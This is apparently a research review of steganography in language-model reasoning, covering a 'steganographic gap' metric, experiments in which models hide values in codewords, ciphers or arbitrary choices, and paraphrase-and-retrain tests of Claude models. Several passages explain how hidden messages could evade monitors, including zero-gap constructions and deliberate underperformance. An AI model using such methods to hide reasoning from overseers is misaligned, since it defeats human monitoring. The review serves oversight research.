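normalised gap = steganographic gap ÷ suspected model's gain

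The accuracies in this table are invented.

| | Without the text | With the text | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected model | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Trusted model | 35% | 55% | 20 points |

The gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.6, so the trusted model cannot get three-fifths of the benefit that the suspected model gets from the text. Comparing only the two models' accuracies with the text would give a gap of 35 points, but the suspected model was already 5 points ahead before either model saw it. If a text makes a model less accurate, the researchers count the model's gain as zero, since it could have ignored the text.

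By this definition, a text is steganographic if the gap is positive. The overseer can measure the gap without decoding the text or comparing it with a sample of innocent reasoning. Even a perfectly secure code produces a gap if it helps the suspected model answer the questions.

Cachin's approach is a special case. Suppose the question is whether a text contains a hidden message, the suspected model always answers correctly, and the trusted model has unlimited computing power. Anwar and colleagues prove that the normalised gap is then 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of ordinary texts and texts with messages. This is also the lowest sum of false-alarm and miss rates that any warden can achieve. The gap equals 1 for a perfectly secure code and 0 for one that the warden can always detect.

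### From plain text to private codes

In their simplest experiment, the researchers had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, write reasoning for three kinds of problem. The same model then read the original reasoning as the suspected model and, as the trusted model, read a copy with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Rot13 doesn't change digits, so the researchers first had the numbers written as words. The normalised gaps below follow from the accuracies in the paper's appendix.

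| Share of words in cipher | Coin-flip puzzles | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap rises smoothly as the text gets harder to read, as expected. But the researchers created that gap by giving one reader a scrambled copy, so the result tests the measure's arithmetic more than its ability to find a code.

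A better test used models that wrote in codewords themselves. In the coin-flip puzzles, a model has to track which side of a coin is up as people turn it over. The researchers instructed and trained one small Qwen model to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The model's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 points, but raised the accuracy of a reader trained on the same puzzles without codewords by only about 4 points, for a normalised gap of 0.92. When the same model acted as both readers, the gap was about zero.

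The number of unfamiliar codewords doesn't predict the gap. A reader trained only on "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points from the four-word code, which left a gap of 0.29. When the text used only "Sun" and "Moon" and the reader had been trained on neither, the gap was 0.70. Both texts used two codewords that were new to the reader, but the four-word code also included two the reader had been trained on.

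The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters, then asked several models to recover a secret value from its text. With GPT-5 as the trusted model, the normalised gap rose from 0.32 after 2,000 training examples to 1.00 after 6,000. The end of this rise is poor evidence that the code became more private. Between 5,000 and 6,000 examples, the fine-tuned model's own success at recovering the value fell from 87% to 24%, so the gap in percentage points shrank from 56 to 24. The normalised gap can therefore reach 1 even when the text is nearly useless to every model.

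GPT-5 also often returned an empty reply to the enciphered text, and the measure can't distinguish a model that can't read a text from one that doesn't try. At 5,000 examples, GPT-5 recovered the value 30% of the time. The ordinary GPT-4.1, an older model that the researchers had used to make the suspected model, recovered it 80% of the time.

### A code that anyone can read

If any capable reader can use a signal, there should be no gap. To check this, the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model to summarise loan applications in a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones, without mentioning nationality. As in the experiment with six loan codes, nationality determined the right decision, which here was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. This code, however, relied on associations that most models share.

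With the summaries, the trained model and the original untrained model both made the right decision 88% of the time. Without them, the untrained model did worse than the trained one, so it gained about twice as much from the summaries, and the normalised gap was −1.00. When the question was the applicant's nationality, neither model gained anything from the summaries, so the gap was zero.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the code was open and therefore not steganographic. That follows from their definition, but it might not reassure an overseer. A trusted model that rejects an applicant because the summary sounds negative has used the signal without knowing that it reflects nationality. The gap is zero when the trusted model benefits from the text as much as the suspected one does, even if the trusted model wouldn't notice anything wrong. Anwar and colleagues add that in the study they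 adapted, much longer training moved the model from an open code like this one to a private code with a positive gap.

### The gap depends on the question

The same text can have no gap on one question and a large gap on another. The researchers showed this by enciphering every word of the GSM8K reasoning but leaving the numbers as digits. The trusted model still found the correct answer 90% of the time, and the gap was less than one point. It presumably picked the answer out of the numbers and equations, which were still legible.

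They then inserted a remark that the model knew it was being tested into about half of the texts, and asked the trusted model which texts contained one. On the MMLU-Pro reasoning, it was right 87% of the time with plain text, 57% with half the words in cipher and 49% with all of them. Checking only whether the trusted model could get the answers would have shown almost no gap.

Getting the right answer is weak evidence that a reader followed the reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) identifies several reasons why one model's reasoning helps another, among them that the reader may extract the answer from the text, use the steps as scaffolding, or already be able to solve the problem. A text that states its answer plainly at the end could therefore show no gap even if the reasoning before it were encoded.

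Hidden information that is irrelevant to the question has no effect on the gap. For example, a watermark that identifies the developer could take many bits, but it wouldn't help anyone solve a mathematics problem. Anwar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the gap depends on how useful the information is, not on its length. Even a single decisive bit can produce a large gap. But it also means the overseer has to know in advance which uses of hidden information to worry about.

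### The gap depends on the trusted model

A trusted model that is weaker than the suspected one can make the gap too low, because the weaker model has more to gain from any help. Qwen2.5-3B solved 15% of the GSM8K problems without the reasoning and 93% with plain reasoning from the 14-billion-parameter model, a gain of 78 points. The larger model started at 32% and gained 59 points, so the gap was −19 points. With a quarter of the words in cipher, the gap was still −2.5 points, and it became positive only when the share reached 30%. An overseer who relied on the smaller model would have missed a substantial loss of readability.

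The paper gives a simple proof that a weak reader can also make text seem to hide information when it doesn't. Suppose the answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the "text" is just that number plus random noise, with nothing hidden in it. A reader that guesses 1 whenever the number is above one half is right about 69% of the time. A reader so limited that it always guesses 1 is right 50% of the time. The 19-point gap is due entirely to the second reader's limitations.

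A model that can recover hidden information may not do so until it is told how. Tailor and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 72 texts containing hidden messages, and it recovered 5 of them. After they explained how to extract the hidden symbols, it recovered 57. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30, although it failed to recover eight messages that it had recovered without the explanation. An overseer who relied on the first results would have greatly underestimated how much hidden information these models could use.

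An overseer looking for an unknown code couldn't give such precise instructions, but could let the trusted model think for longer. When Anwar and colleagues made trusted models think longer about text with the codewords "Sun" and "Moon", the gap shrank, and the models more often worked out what the words meant.

A copy of the suspected model has one advantage as the reader, which is that it predicts the model's behaviour exactly. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) divide a monitor's errors into those from misjudging what the model will do given its reasoning and those from misjudging whether that behaviour is a problem. They prove that using the suspected model as its own monitor eliminates the first kind.

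A copy of the suspected model can't be used to measure the steganographic gap, though. It can decode the text as well as the original can, so the gap is zero whatever the text contains. The trusted model has to match the suspected model's ability without sharing its code, and these requirements conflict. GPT-4.1's success with its fine-tuned relative's cipher suggests that closely related models may be able to read some of each other's codes.

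### Messages that leave no gap

Anwar and colleagues state three conditions for using the measure:

- The overseer can intercept the text and replay it to both models.
- The overseer can observe what each model decides without letting it do anything irreversible.
- The hidden information affects decisions during the test, rather than weeks later.

A developer can usually meet the first two conditions for a chain of thought. Outsiders often can't meet even the first, because some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning. The third condition is the most serious limitation, since a model might store information for use much later.

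The paper also proves that some hidden messages leave a gap of exactly zero, even with perfect measurements. Both proofs assume that the two readers use the open part of the text equally well, and that only the suspected model has the key to an unbreakable cipher.

Anwar and colleagues' first proof shows that a test can miss a hidden message whatever the overseer includes in it, as long as something left out of the test becomes available later. Suppose the correct decision on a loan is equally likely to be "accept" or "reject", and the application has a random reference number that the model will see in real use but the overseer has left out of the test. The model hides the correct decision in its text if the number is even and the opposite decision if it is odd. During the test, the hidden decision is right half the time, so it helps neither the suspected model nor the trusted one, and there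 is no gap between them. Once the number is available, the suspected model can decide correctly every time, while the trusted model still can't read the hidden decision. The missing information could be as subtle as a sign that the model is no longer being tested.

The other proof shows that no finite list of questions can detect all hidden information. For any such list, a model could hide the result of a coin toss unrelated to every question, and the gap would be zero on the whole list. But if someone asked how the coin landed, the suspected model would always be right and the trusted model would be right half the time, a gap of 50 points.

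Hidden information goes undetected only if it is useless for every question on the list, and adding questions can only make this harder. A long hidden calculation towards a harmful goal would probably help with some question that a careful overseer would think to ask, but a one-bit signal agreed in advance might not.

A model could also close the gap by deliberately doing badly on the test. It would have to lower its score to match the trusted model's without knowing that score. To make this harder, the paper suggests keeping the trusted model's identity secret or using several trusted models.

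### When the strongest model has no peer

The measure requires a trusted model of comparable ability, which may not exist for the strongest systems. Weaker models already have trouble with ordinary reasoning from strong models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave progressively longer portions to two much smaller models and recorded how often the smaller models reached the right answer.

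Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39 that hardly changed after allowing for length. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. Nobody had planted a code in any of this text. Most likely, some strong models skip steps they don't need to write down, which would produce a positive gap with a weak trusted model even if nothing was hidden.

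Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring the gap with several trusted models of increasing strength. If the gap disappears as the trusted models get stronger, it probably reflected a difference in ability, while a gap that persists makes a private code more likely. This test is sensible but least conclusive for the most capable model, because no trusted model is as strong. If a gap remained in that case, an overseer could report only that the text holds something the best trusted reader can't use.

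They also propose fixing the reader as a person, or as a model that approximates human understanding. The gap would then measure how much of the reasoning's value people can't get from reading it, whether because it contains a code or is too difficult. That quantity may matter more for oversight, but it no longer isolates hidden information.

### Accuracy points are not bits

The gap is measured in percentage points of accuracy, so it can't be compared with a capacity such as Roger and Greenblatt's three bits per kilobyte. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues partly connect the two measures. They prove that if a text adds I nats of Shannon information about an answer beyond what the prompt provides, it can raise an ideal reader's accuracy by at most √(2I). A rise of 50 percentage points therefore requires at least 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits.

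But the bound assumes an ideal reader with unlimited computing power, so it fails for real models in the case that matters most here, where the problem already determines the answer. GSM8K problems are like this, so the bound would allow no improvement from the reasoning, yet the reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy by 59 points.

The original, logarithmic form of usable information is measured in bits, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites as an advantage that it puts many kinds of comparison on one scale. An overseer could use it to compute a gap in bits, but this would require the unreliable probability comparisons that Anwar and colleagues wanted to avoid. The result would still count only the bits that helped with one particular question, which may be far fewer than the text contains. On a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely, one hidden bit is enough to produce the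 largest possible gap of 50 points, and more hidden bits wouldn't change it.

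## Can models compute through a hidden channel, or only pass messages?

A model can use one hidden bit to pass on a decision it has already reached. To reach a decision through hidden text, it has to read back each hidden value, compute the next one and hide that too. Extra room for hidden bits doesn't help a model that can't do this.

### How many bits a hidden computation needs

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone rearranges the cups ten times. A model that tracks the ball in hidden text has to record one of five positions each time, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so ten rearrangements take about 23 bits. If a paraphraser lets through 3 bits per kilobyte, the model needs nearly 8 kilobytes of text. Without paraphrasing, at the 600 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt measured for Llama, about 40 bytes would have enough entropy.

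The model needs less text if it can follow several moves at once in its activations. If it can follow four, it only has to store the ball's position after the fourth and eighth moves. Those two positions take 4.6 bits, which require about 1.5 kilobytes of paraphrased text.

Errors also compound, because each value depends on the one before. If the model recovers each value correctly 90% of the time, it will complete ten steps without a mistake only 35% of the time.

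### A task that the model can't do in its head

A test of hidden reasoning shows little if the model could have solved the task without the hidden text. For example, a transformer can work out in a single pass whether a list of 0s and 1s has an odd or even total, so hiding the correct running totals in its answer would show only that it can pass messages.

Schulz and colleagues therefore use the cup game as well as running sums. The game has two kinds of move, and the ball's final position depends on the order of the moves. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, the game lies outside TC⁰, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow arbitrarily long games without writing something down.

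The researchers acknowledge that the theory covers only long sequences. It doesn't settle what happens in a game of ten moves, because combining ten moves in pairs takes only four rounds, which might fit within a model's layers. So they also measure how well each model does when it must answer at once, and look for an improvement over that baseline. A second baseline, in which the model reasons openly in plain text, shows the best result to expect from it.

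### Hiding, reasoning, and doing both

To test steganographic reasoning, the researchers had the model answer an ordinary request while recording each step of an unrelated calculation in its answer. The model wrote the result on the last line, which the researchers removed before showing the text to a monitor. In the messaging test, the prompt supplied the values to hide. In the encoded reasoning test, the model wrote its reasoning in code words and had no ordinary request to answer.

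The researchers switched off the model's chain of thought and tested all three behaviours in its answers, so that a failure couldn't be due to models' limited control over how they write their reasoning.

Most of the codes used the formatting of words or sentences, so they could be applied to any text without changing its meaning. The monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10 for content that didn't serve the request, and a score of 3 or less counted as covert. In a check of the monitor, at least 94% of ordinary answers scored 3 or less, compared with at most 15% of answers with conspicuous insertions. However, the monitor didn't have the codes, and with them it could have decoded the formatting directly.

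The researchers tried the simplest way to elicit the behaviours, describing the code in a prompt with two worked examples, on eight leading models with sequences of ten steps. Several could hide a message well. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, recorded 87% of the values correctly with an average suspicion score of 1.2. When the models had to compute the values themselves, they were either accurate or covert, but almost never both.

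The models got the first few hidden values right and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models computed those first values in their activations and copied them into the text, but never used the text to compute later ones. In the cup game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than when it answered immediately. GPT-5.5 did gain from encoded reasoning, but giving it up to five examples of steganographic reasoning made no difference.

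### What training adds

The second method used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Training rewarded correct hidden values and reduced the reward as the monitor's suspicion rose. The model had to track a two-valued state over five steps, so guessing would get half the values right.

The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. Its steganographic reasoning was still only 69% accurate at the last evaluation, after 760 steps. Even that overstates its progress, because a model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three would average 70%. The trained model did roughly this. It always got the first value right, but its accuracy was near chance from the third onwards.

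The code might have been a poor fit for the model, so the researchers also let the model design its own. Over ten steps, the model reached 99% on messaging and 98% on encoded reasoning, but stayed between 54% and 59% on steganographic reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only after the model has produced it by chance. The third method, supervised fine-tuning, avoids this problem by training the model on texts in which a program has already applied the code correctly. The table shows how many training steps six models needed to record 95% of the hidden values correctly. Both calculations had more than two states, and the running sum had nine steps.

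| Model | Running sum, messaging | Running sum, steganographic reasoning | Cup game, messaging | Cup game, steganographic reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not reached by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not reached by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not reached by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not reached by 19,000 |
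| Inkling | 1,000 | Not reached by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. This fits an earlier result in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025), where fine-tuning taught a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in a simple cipher that prompting had failed to get open models to use. Steganographic reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging in the six cases where a model learned it. In the other five, the model never reached 95%, although the researchers stopped two of those runs after only about twice as many steps as messaging had needed.

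When a model did learn, it could learn late and quickly. On the running sum, Qwen got no nine-value sequence entirely right in its first 4,300 steps. Its accuracy on whole sequences stayed below 10% until about step 9,500, then passed 90% within roughly 900 more steps. Accuracy on individual values had been rising gradually throughout, but a developer who tested only for complete hidden computations would have had little warning.

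Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from how much the model must do in a single pass. Steganographic reasoning requires it to compute while writing ordinary text, whereas messaging involves no computing and encoded reasoning involves no ordinary text. The experiments weren't designed to test this explanation, which predicts that hidden reasoning should be easier when the ordinary text takes little thought.

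### A cover full of arbitrary choices

One request that fits that description is a knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The prompt told the model to try a number of random packings and report the best. Since it doesn't matter which packings the model tries, it can use the choice to store hidden values. Trying 24 packings of five items involves 120 yes-or-no choices, which could hold up to 120 bits, more than the 24 bits needed to track a two-valued state for 24 steps.

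GPT-5.5 could do this from examples in its prompt. All its hidden values were correct, and it got the final result right 92% of the time. When it had to answer immediately, it was right 46% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The other eight models the researchers tried, including Claude Sonnet 5, fell to chance before the end of the sequence.

Training also worked for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had failed with ordinary text. With reinforcement learning, it learned to track the state over nine steps within about twenty training steps. The researchers had rewarded each correct hidden value in that run, which no real developer would do, so they repeated it with a reward for the final result alone, still reduced for suspicious text. The same model stayed at chance for all 40 training steps. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters reached 100% by step 30, and its hidden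 values also became correct, although it wasn't rewarded for them.

This is the most worrying result in the paper, because developers train reasoning models by rewarding final answers. But the prompt still described the code, so the larger model only had to discover that using it helped. Its text was also fairly conspicuous. The suspicion score averaged 5.2 and had fallen to about 4 by the time the researchers stopped the run, which is above the threshold for covert text, though the score was still falling.

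Schulz and colleagues point out that the transcripts of AI agents contain many arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in a program. A faithful paraphraser would often keep these choices, but an overseer could stop the model from making some of them. In the knapsack problem, for example, an ordinary program could pick the random packings instead.

### Does the model use what it has hidden?

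To check whether the trained models relied on their hidden values, the researchers changed one partway through a text and let the model continue. A model that uses the text should carry the error forward, while one that recomputes everything from the prompt should return to the correct values.

The two knapsack models trained by reinforcement learning carried the error into 84% and 71% of later values. The Qwen model fine-tuned on running sums almost always ignored an error in the first value, but when the error came after the fourth, 80% to 95% of later values reflected it. So the Qwen model seems able to recompute three or four steps in its activations, but to need the text for longer calculations. The models that never learned also got the hidden values wrong at about that point.

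Some other models were less consistent. After an error in the running sum, 28% of Nemotron's later values carried the error forward and 43% returned to the correct sequence, so much of the reasoning it appeared to do through the text may have happened elsewhere. Schulz and colleagues say they have good but not conclusive evidence that the successful models reason through the hidden values.

They ran this test only on trained models. For GPT-5.5, the evidence is that it does much better than when it answers immediately. But extra text can sometimes help a model by giving it more tokens to compute over, even if the text carries no useful values. Ruling that out would also require comparing this performance with GPT-5.5's performance after it writes the same amount of irrelevant text.

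### A comparison with 400 full stops

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) made that kind of comparison, testing five Claude and GPT models on arithmetic, equations and mazes. It set the difficulty separately for each model and kept only problems that the model could solve with plain written reasoning but not by answering directly. The model then had to answer an unrelated question while hiding its working for the problem in an acrostic, a code that uses initial letters. For comparison, it also attempted each problem after writing 400 full stops.

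A hidden solution counted as a success only if the answer was correct, a monitor noticed nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when answering directly and when answering after the full stops. The success rate was at most 11% for any combination of model and task, and usually zero.

Karpov also counted the problems that a model solved with only one of the two methods. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems only with the full stops and none only with the other method. The counts were 35 and 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 18 and 9 for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4-mini they were 14 and 11, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the models therefore did better when they wrote nothing meaningful, probably because hiding used up capacity that they could have spent on the problem.

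The same models could hide information when they didn't have to reason. In a small screening test, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both hid ten-digit messages without error. Ten arbitrary digits hold 33 bits, more than the 23 bits needed to follow ten moves of the cup game. Karpov concludes that the models are limited by the difficulty of reasoning and hiding information at the same time, not by the channel's capacity.

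That seems right for short computations, but hiding alone becomes harder as the sequence gets longer. In a larger test of hiding with 34 models, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, recording 92% of the numbers correctly in four-digit sequences. This fell to 79% for eight digits and 12% for fifty, even though the sequences were regular counts, which are easier to track than arbitrary digits. The model made no errors on eight single-digit numbers, so multi-digit numbers caused much of the difficulty.

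Karpov tested reasoning with only one type of code, and a different type might have suited the models better. Removing the table matching letters to digits didn't help. The study also used only prompting, so it can't show what a model could learn with training.

### An early sign that didn't hold up

Before these studies, *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) provided the best evidence that a prompted model could reason in hidden text. It reported that leading models could hide messages, along with a small gain in reasoning. GPT-4.5 had to track which of two directions a figure faced as it turned around. The model was right about 75.5% of the time when told to hide its working with either of two codes, and 72.1% of the time without them.

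Schulz and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain with seven models of similar ability, because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Two improved. But the prompts with codes also explained the task more fully than the prompts without them. When every prompt included the fuller explanation, one code no longer helped. The other still helped the same two models, by 3.7 points for GPT-5-nano and 5.3 for Qwen3-235B in a larger follow-up.

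The researchers then decoded the answers. Only 10% of the hidden values were correct for GPT-5-nano and 33% for Qwen3-235B, below the 50% that guessing would give, because the models rarely used the code. Answers with more correct values were no more likely to end in the right result, so the improvement didn't come through the hidden channel. Schulz and colleagues suspect that being told to encode one value per sentence led the models to work through the task one move at a time, but they haven't tested this.

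### From toy tasks to the strongest models

Schulz and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what current models can do, because they told the models exactly what to hide or trained them on correct examples, and the calculations were far simpler than planning sabotage. A model that can't track a ball under these conditions is unlikely to hide a plan by accident. Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025) also supports this conclusion, since a production model trained to make both its reasoning and its output look harmless couldn't use that reasoning to do better.

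This argument is strongest for the small and medium-sized models that Schulz and colleagues trained. They tested the leading models only by prompting, which is the weakest of the three methods. They also left Claude models out of the tests with ordinary text because those models often refused. A model that refuses may still be able to do the task. Neither they nor Karpov tested GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models find it easier to compute through a hidden channel. In the knapsack experiments, only GPT-5.5 succeeded from a prompt, and only the larger Qwen model learned from the final result alone. But in supervised training, Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, was still near chance after twice as many steps as it had needed to learn to pass messages. The much smaller Inkling-Small learned to compute in fewer than three times the steps it had needed for messages.

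If the main obstacle is how much a model can do in one pass, recent progress should be reducing it. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text. Such a model could take more steps between one hidden value and the next, so it would need fewer hidden bits and might have more capacity left for the ordinary text. It might also solve a ten-step test in its activations, so researchers would need longer tasks to tell whether it was using the text.

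None of this shows that GPT-6 Astra can reason steganographically in ordinary prose. But Qwen's sudden improvement after more than 9,000 steps is a reason not to rely too much on failures in short training runs. Schulz and colleagues couldn't afford larger reinforcement learning runs on the leading models and would like the companies that own those models to try them.

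## Do models trained so far depend on hidden information in their reasoning?

Most of the models that managed to reason in hidden text were given instructions for a code or many worked examples. Ordinary reasoning models don't get this help, but their training mostly rewards the final answer, so they could still learn to store information in their choice of words. If their performance depends on that information, rewording their reasoning should make them perform worse.

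Lanham and colleagues tried an early version of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They reworded the first part of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue from there. On nearly all their tasks, the model was about as accurate as when it continued from the original wording. But their model predated the heavy reinforcement learning that developers now use to train reasoning, and a private code would be most likely to develop during that training.

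### Retraining a model on reworded reasoning

In 2025 Roger, one of the two researchers behind the encoder and paraphraser game, ran a more demanding test at Anthropic. It used an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Roger collected 10,000 of the model's chains of thought from math problems it had solved correctly and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them.

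Roger then trained two copies of the base model, the raw text predictor from which Anthropic had made Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He trained one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases, and each copy then wrote its own reasoning for new problems. If the original wording held useful hidden information, the copy trained on the paraphrases should do worse, because its training data lacked that information.

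The paraphraser had to standardise the style and choose some wording at random, so a copy couldn't learn an altered version of the code. It also had to use common formatting, so an unfamiliar style wouldn't make its text harder to learn.

On 1,500 answers to problems from MATH, a standard set of competition-style questions, the copy trained on paraphrases was only about 1.4 percentage points less accurate. Four weaker base models scored much lower, but they too did about equally well with either version. When one of these was trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, it did no better than when it answered directly, so extra tokens alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning.

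Roger also tried deleting words at random. Deleting 5% of them slightly lowered one weaker model's accuracy, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. The drop was about the same for original and paraphrased text. If the originals had contained a delicate code that paraphrasing destroyed, the deletions should have lowered accuracy more for the originals. Roger considers the result ambiguous, though, because models have trouble learning from badly damaged text regardless.

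The paraphrases were not perfectly faithful. In one published example, the model correctly works out that a trigonometric value is −2, then pauses to double-check. The paraphrase renders this pause as "This is wrong." Such errors should have widened the gap between the two copies, so the small gap is more impressive.

### From a small gap to a bound

Some hidden information may have survived paraphrasing, so its full contribution could be larger than 1.4 points. After reading the paraphrases, Roger judged that they must have broken at least a fifth of any links between the wording and the later reasoning. If breaking a fifth of the links lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, breaking all of them would lower it by 7 points. Written reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 points in total, so on this estimate at most about a seventh of the benefit came from hidden information in the wording. By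 the same arithmetic, a 5-point gap on a future model could mean that hidden information contributed as much as 25 points. Roger said that a 5-point gap would be very concerning.

The factor of five is a judgement that assumes the benefit falls in proportion to the number of broken links. A code that repeated each bit several times could lose a fifth of its links and keep almost all of its benefit, and the bound would then be too low.

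The gap is also uncertain. If both copies were right about 80% of the time and their answers were independent, chance would typically shift the gap by about 1.5 points. The true gap could then plausibly be as large as 4 points, which would raise the bound to 20, still less than half the benefit of written reasoning.

Roger also cautions that the first few steps of reasoning may help far more than the rest. Suppose a few readable lines gain 45 of the 50 points, and thousands of further tokens add the last five. Hidden reasoning worth only five points could then make up most of the model's reasoning. An overseer worried that a model can think privately would care about this even if it had little effect on the test score.

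The model was also allowed to reason at length. A tight limit might give a model more reason to compress its reasoning into a private code. Roger agrees that shorter reasoning is worth testing, but thinks the results mostly rule out an earlier prediction that even mild pressure on length would produce a lot of hidden reasoning because English is so inefficient.

### Rewording the text while the model reasons

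Retraining shows whether a model can reach the same accuracy without the original wording, but not whether the model that wrote the text was using that wording. A more direct test would be to interrupt the model after each paragraph, paraphrase what it had written, and make it continue from the paraphrase.

Roger tried this briefly, and it seemed to distract the model. Asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7 points, five times the gap in the retraining test. If paraphrasing had lowered accuracy further, the cause could have been either the removal of a code or the model having to continue from text in an unfamiliar style.

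A cleaner version would first train the model on its own unparaphrased reasoning, divided into blocks, until the division no longer hurt its performance, and only then add the paraphraser. Training the model to continue from paraphrased blocks would also reduce the distraction, but it could let the model learn a code that survives paraphrasing.

### Two readings of either result

Anwar and colleagues argue that the paraphrase-and-retrain test can't settle the question, because either result is compatible with either answer.

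| Result | If the original model used no code | If the original model used a code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both copies do equally well | There was nothing to remove | The code survived paraphrasing, or neither copy learned it |
| The copy trained on paraphrases does worse | The paraphraser dropped useful steps, or its text was harder to learn from | The paraphraser removed the code |

Their experiment with loan summaries shows that a code can survive aggressive paraphrasing, as two codes based on meaning did. The other possibility in that cell is that 10,000 examples are too few to teach the code to the base model, which starts without it. Both copies would then work without the code and score about the same, even though the original model had depended on it.

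As Anwar and colleagues acknowledge, Roger had already pointed out that both steps of the test could confound the results. But a small gap is more informative than it appears from the table. The second copy will be worse if the paraphraser drops steps, writes awkwardly or removes a code. If the gap is small, these effects together are probably small too, unless the paraphrases' tidier style made them easier to learn from and hid a loss. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the wording contained no code that the paraphraser would have destroyed and a copy could have learned.

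The experiment is much weaker evidence against codes based on meaning than against codes based on wording. Roger shares this concern. He guesses that current models use both kinds of code equally little, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Comparing the accuracy of the copy trained on the originals with that of the model that wrote them could help show whether the copy had failed to learn a code. If the two were equally accurate, the copy would be very unlikely to have missed anything important. If the copy were less accurate, failure to learn a code would be one of several possible reasons.

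Like the steganographic gap, the test doesn't need a sample of reasoning known to contain no hidden information, but it can reveal only hidden information that helps with the problems in the test. For example, a hidden note about whether someone was watching wouldn't change a score on mathematics problems.

### What Anthropic has reported about newer models

In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have published tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning. Its most recent test at that time was in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document released with the model that described its safety testing.

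Anthropic repeated Roger's procedure with 11,000 mathematics transcripts. It used a newer paraphraser, based on Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions that made it less likely to repeat large chunks of the original. It also cut each reply to the user down to the final answer, so the two copies of the model could learn the working only from the reasoning text. The copies then attempted each question in AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, 16 times, and their performance was "very similar".

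Anthropic concluded that any information the paraphraser failed to preserve made no meaningful contribution to the model's performance. This follows fairly directly, although AIME has only 30 questions a year, and with 480 answers per copy, a real difference of two or three points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Anthropic also concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in mathematical reasoning. This also assumes that people can understand whatever a paraphraser preserves, which would be false for a semantic code.

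The test was expensive, so Anthropic ran it before training ended, on a version of the model that had been through most of its reinforcement learning. Anthropic expected the final model to give similar results because it thought encoded reasoning would emerge gradually, if at all. But hidden reasoning improved suddenly in the Qwen model that Schulz and colleagues trained, which is a reason for some doubt.

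Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, describes their reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The text is often full of jargon or written in clipped phrases, and a few passages are almost completely illegible. The card's table of contents lists no paraphrase-and-retrain test.

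Anthropic tested how often Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a known route to the solution when it answered mathematics and physics questions correctly. It did so about as often as other recent Claude models, which suggests that its reasoning on these questions was still largely visible. Anthropic also measured how well the model could follow instructions about its reasoning text, such as avoiding a certain word, since a model needs some control over how it writes to hide information. In similar tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for Claude Mythos Preview.

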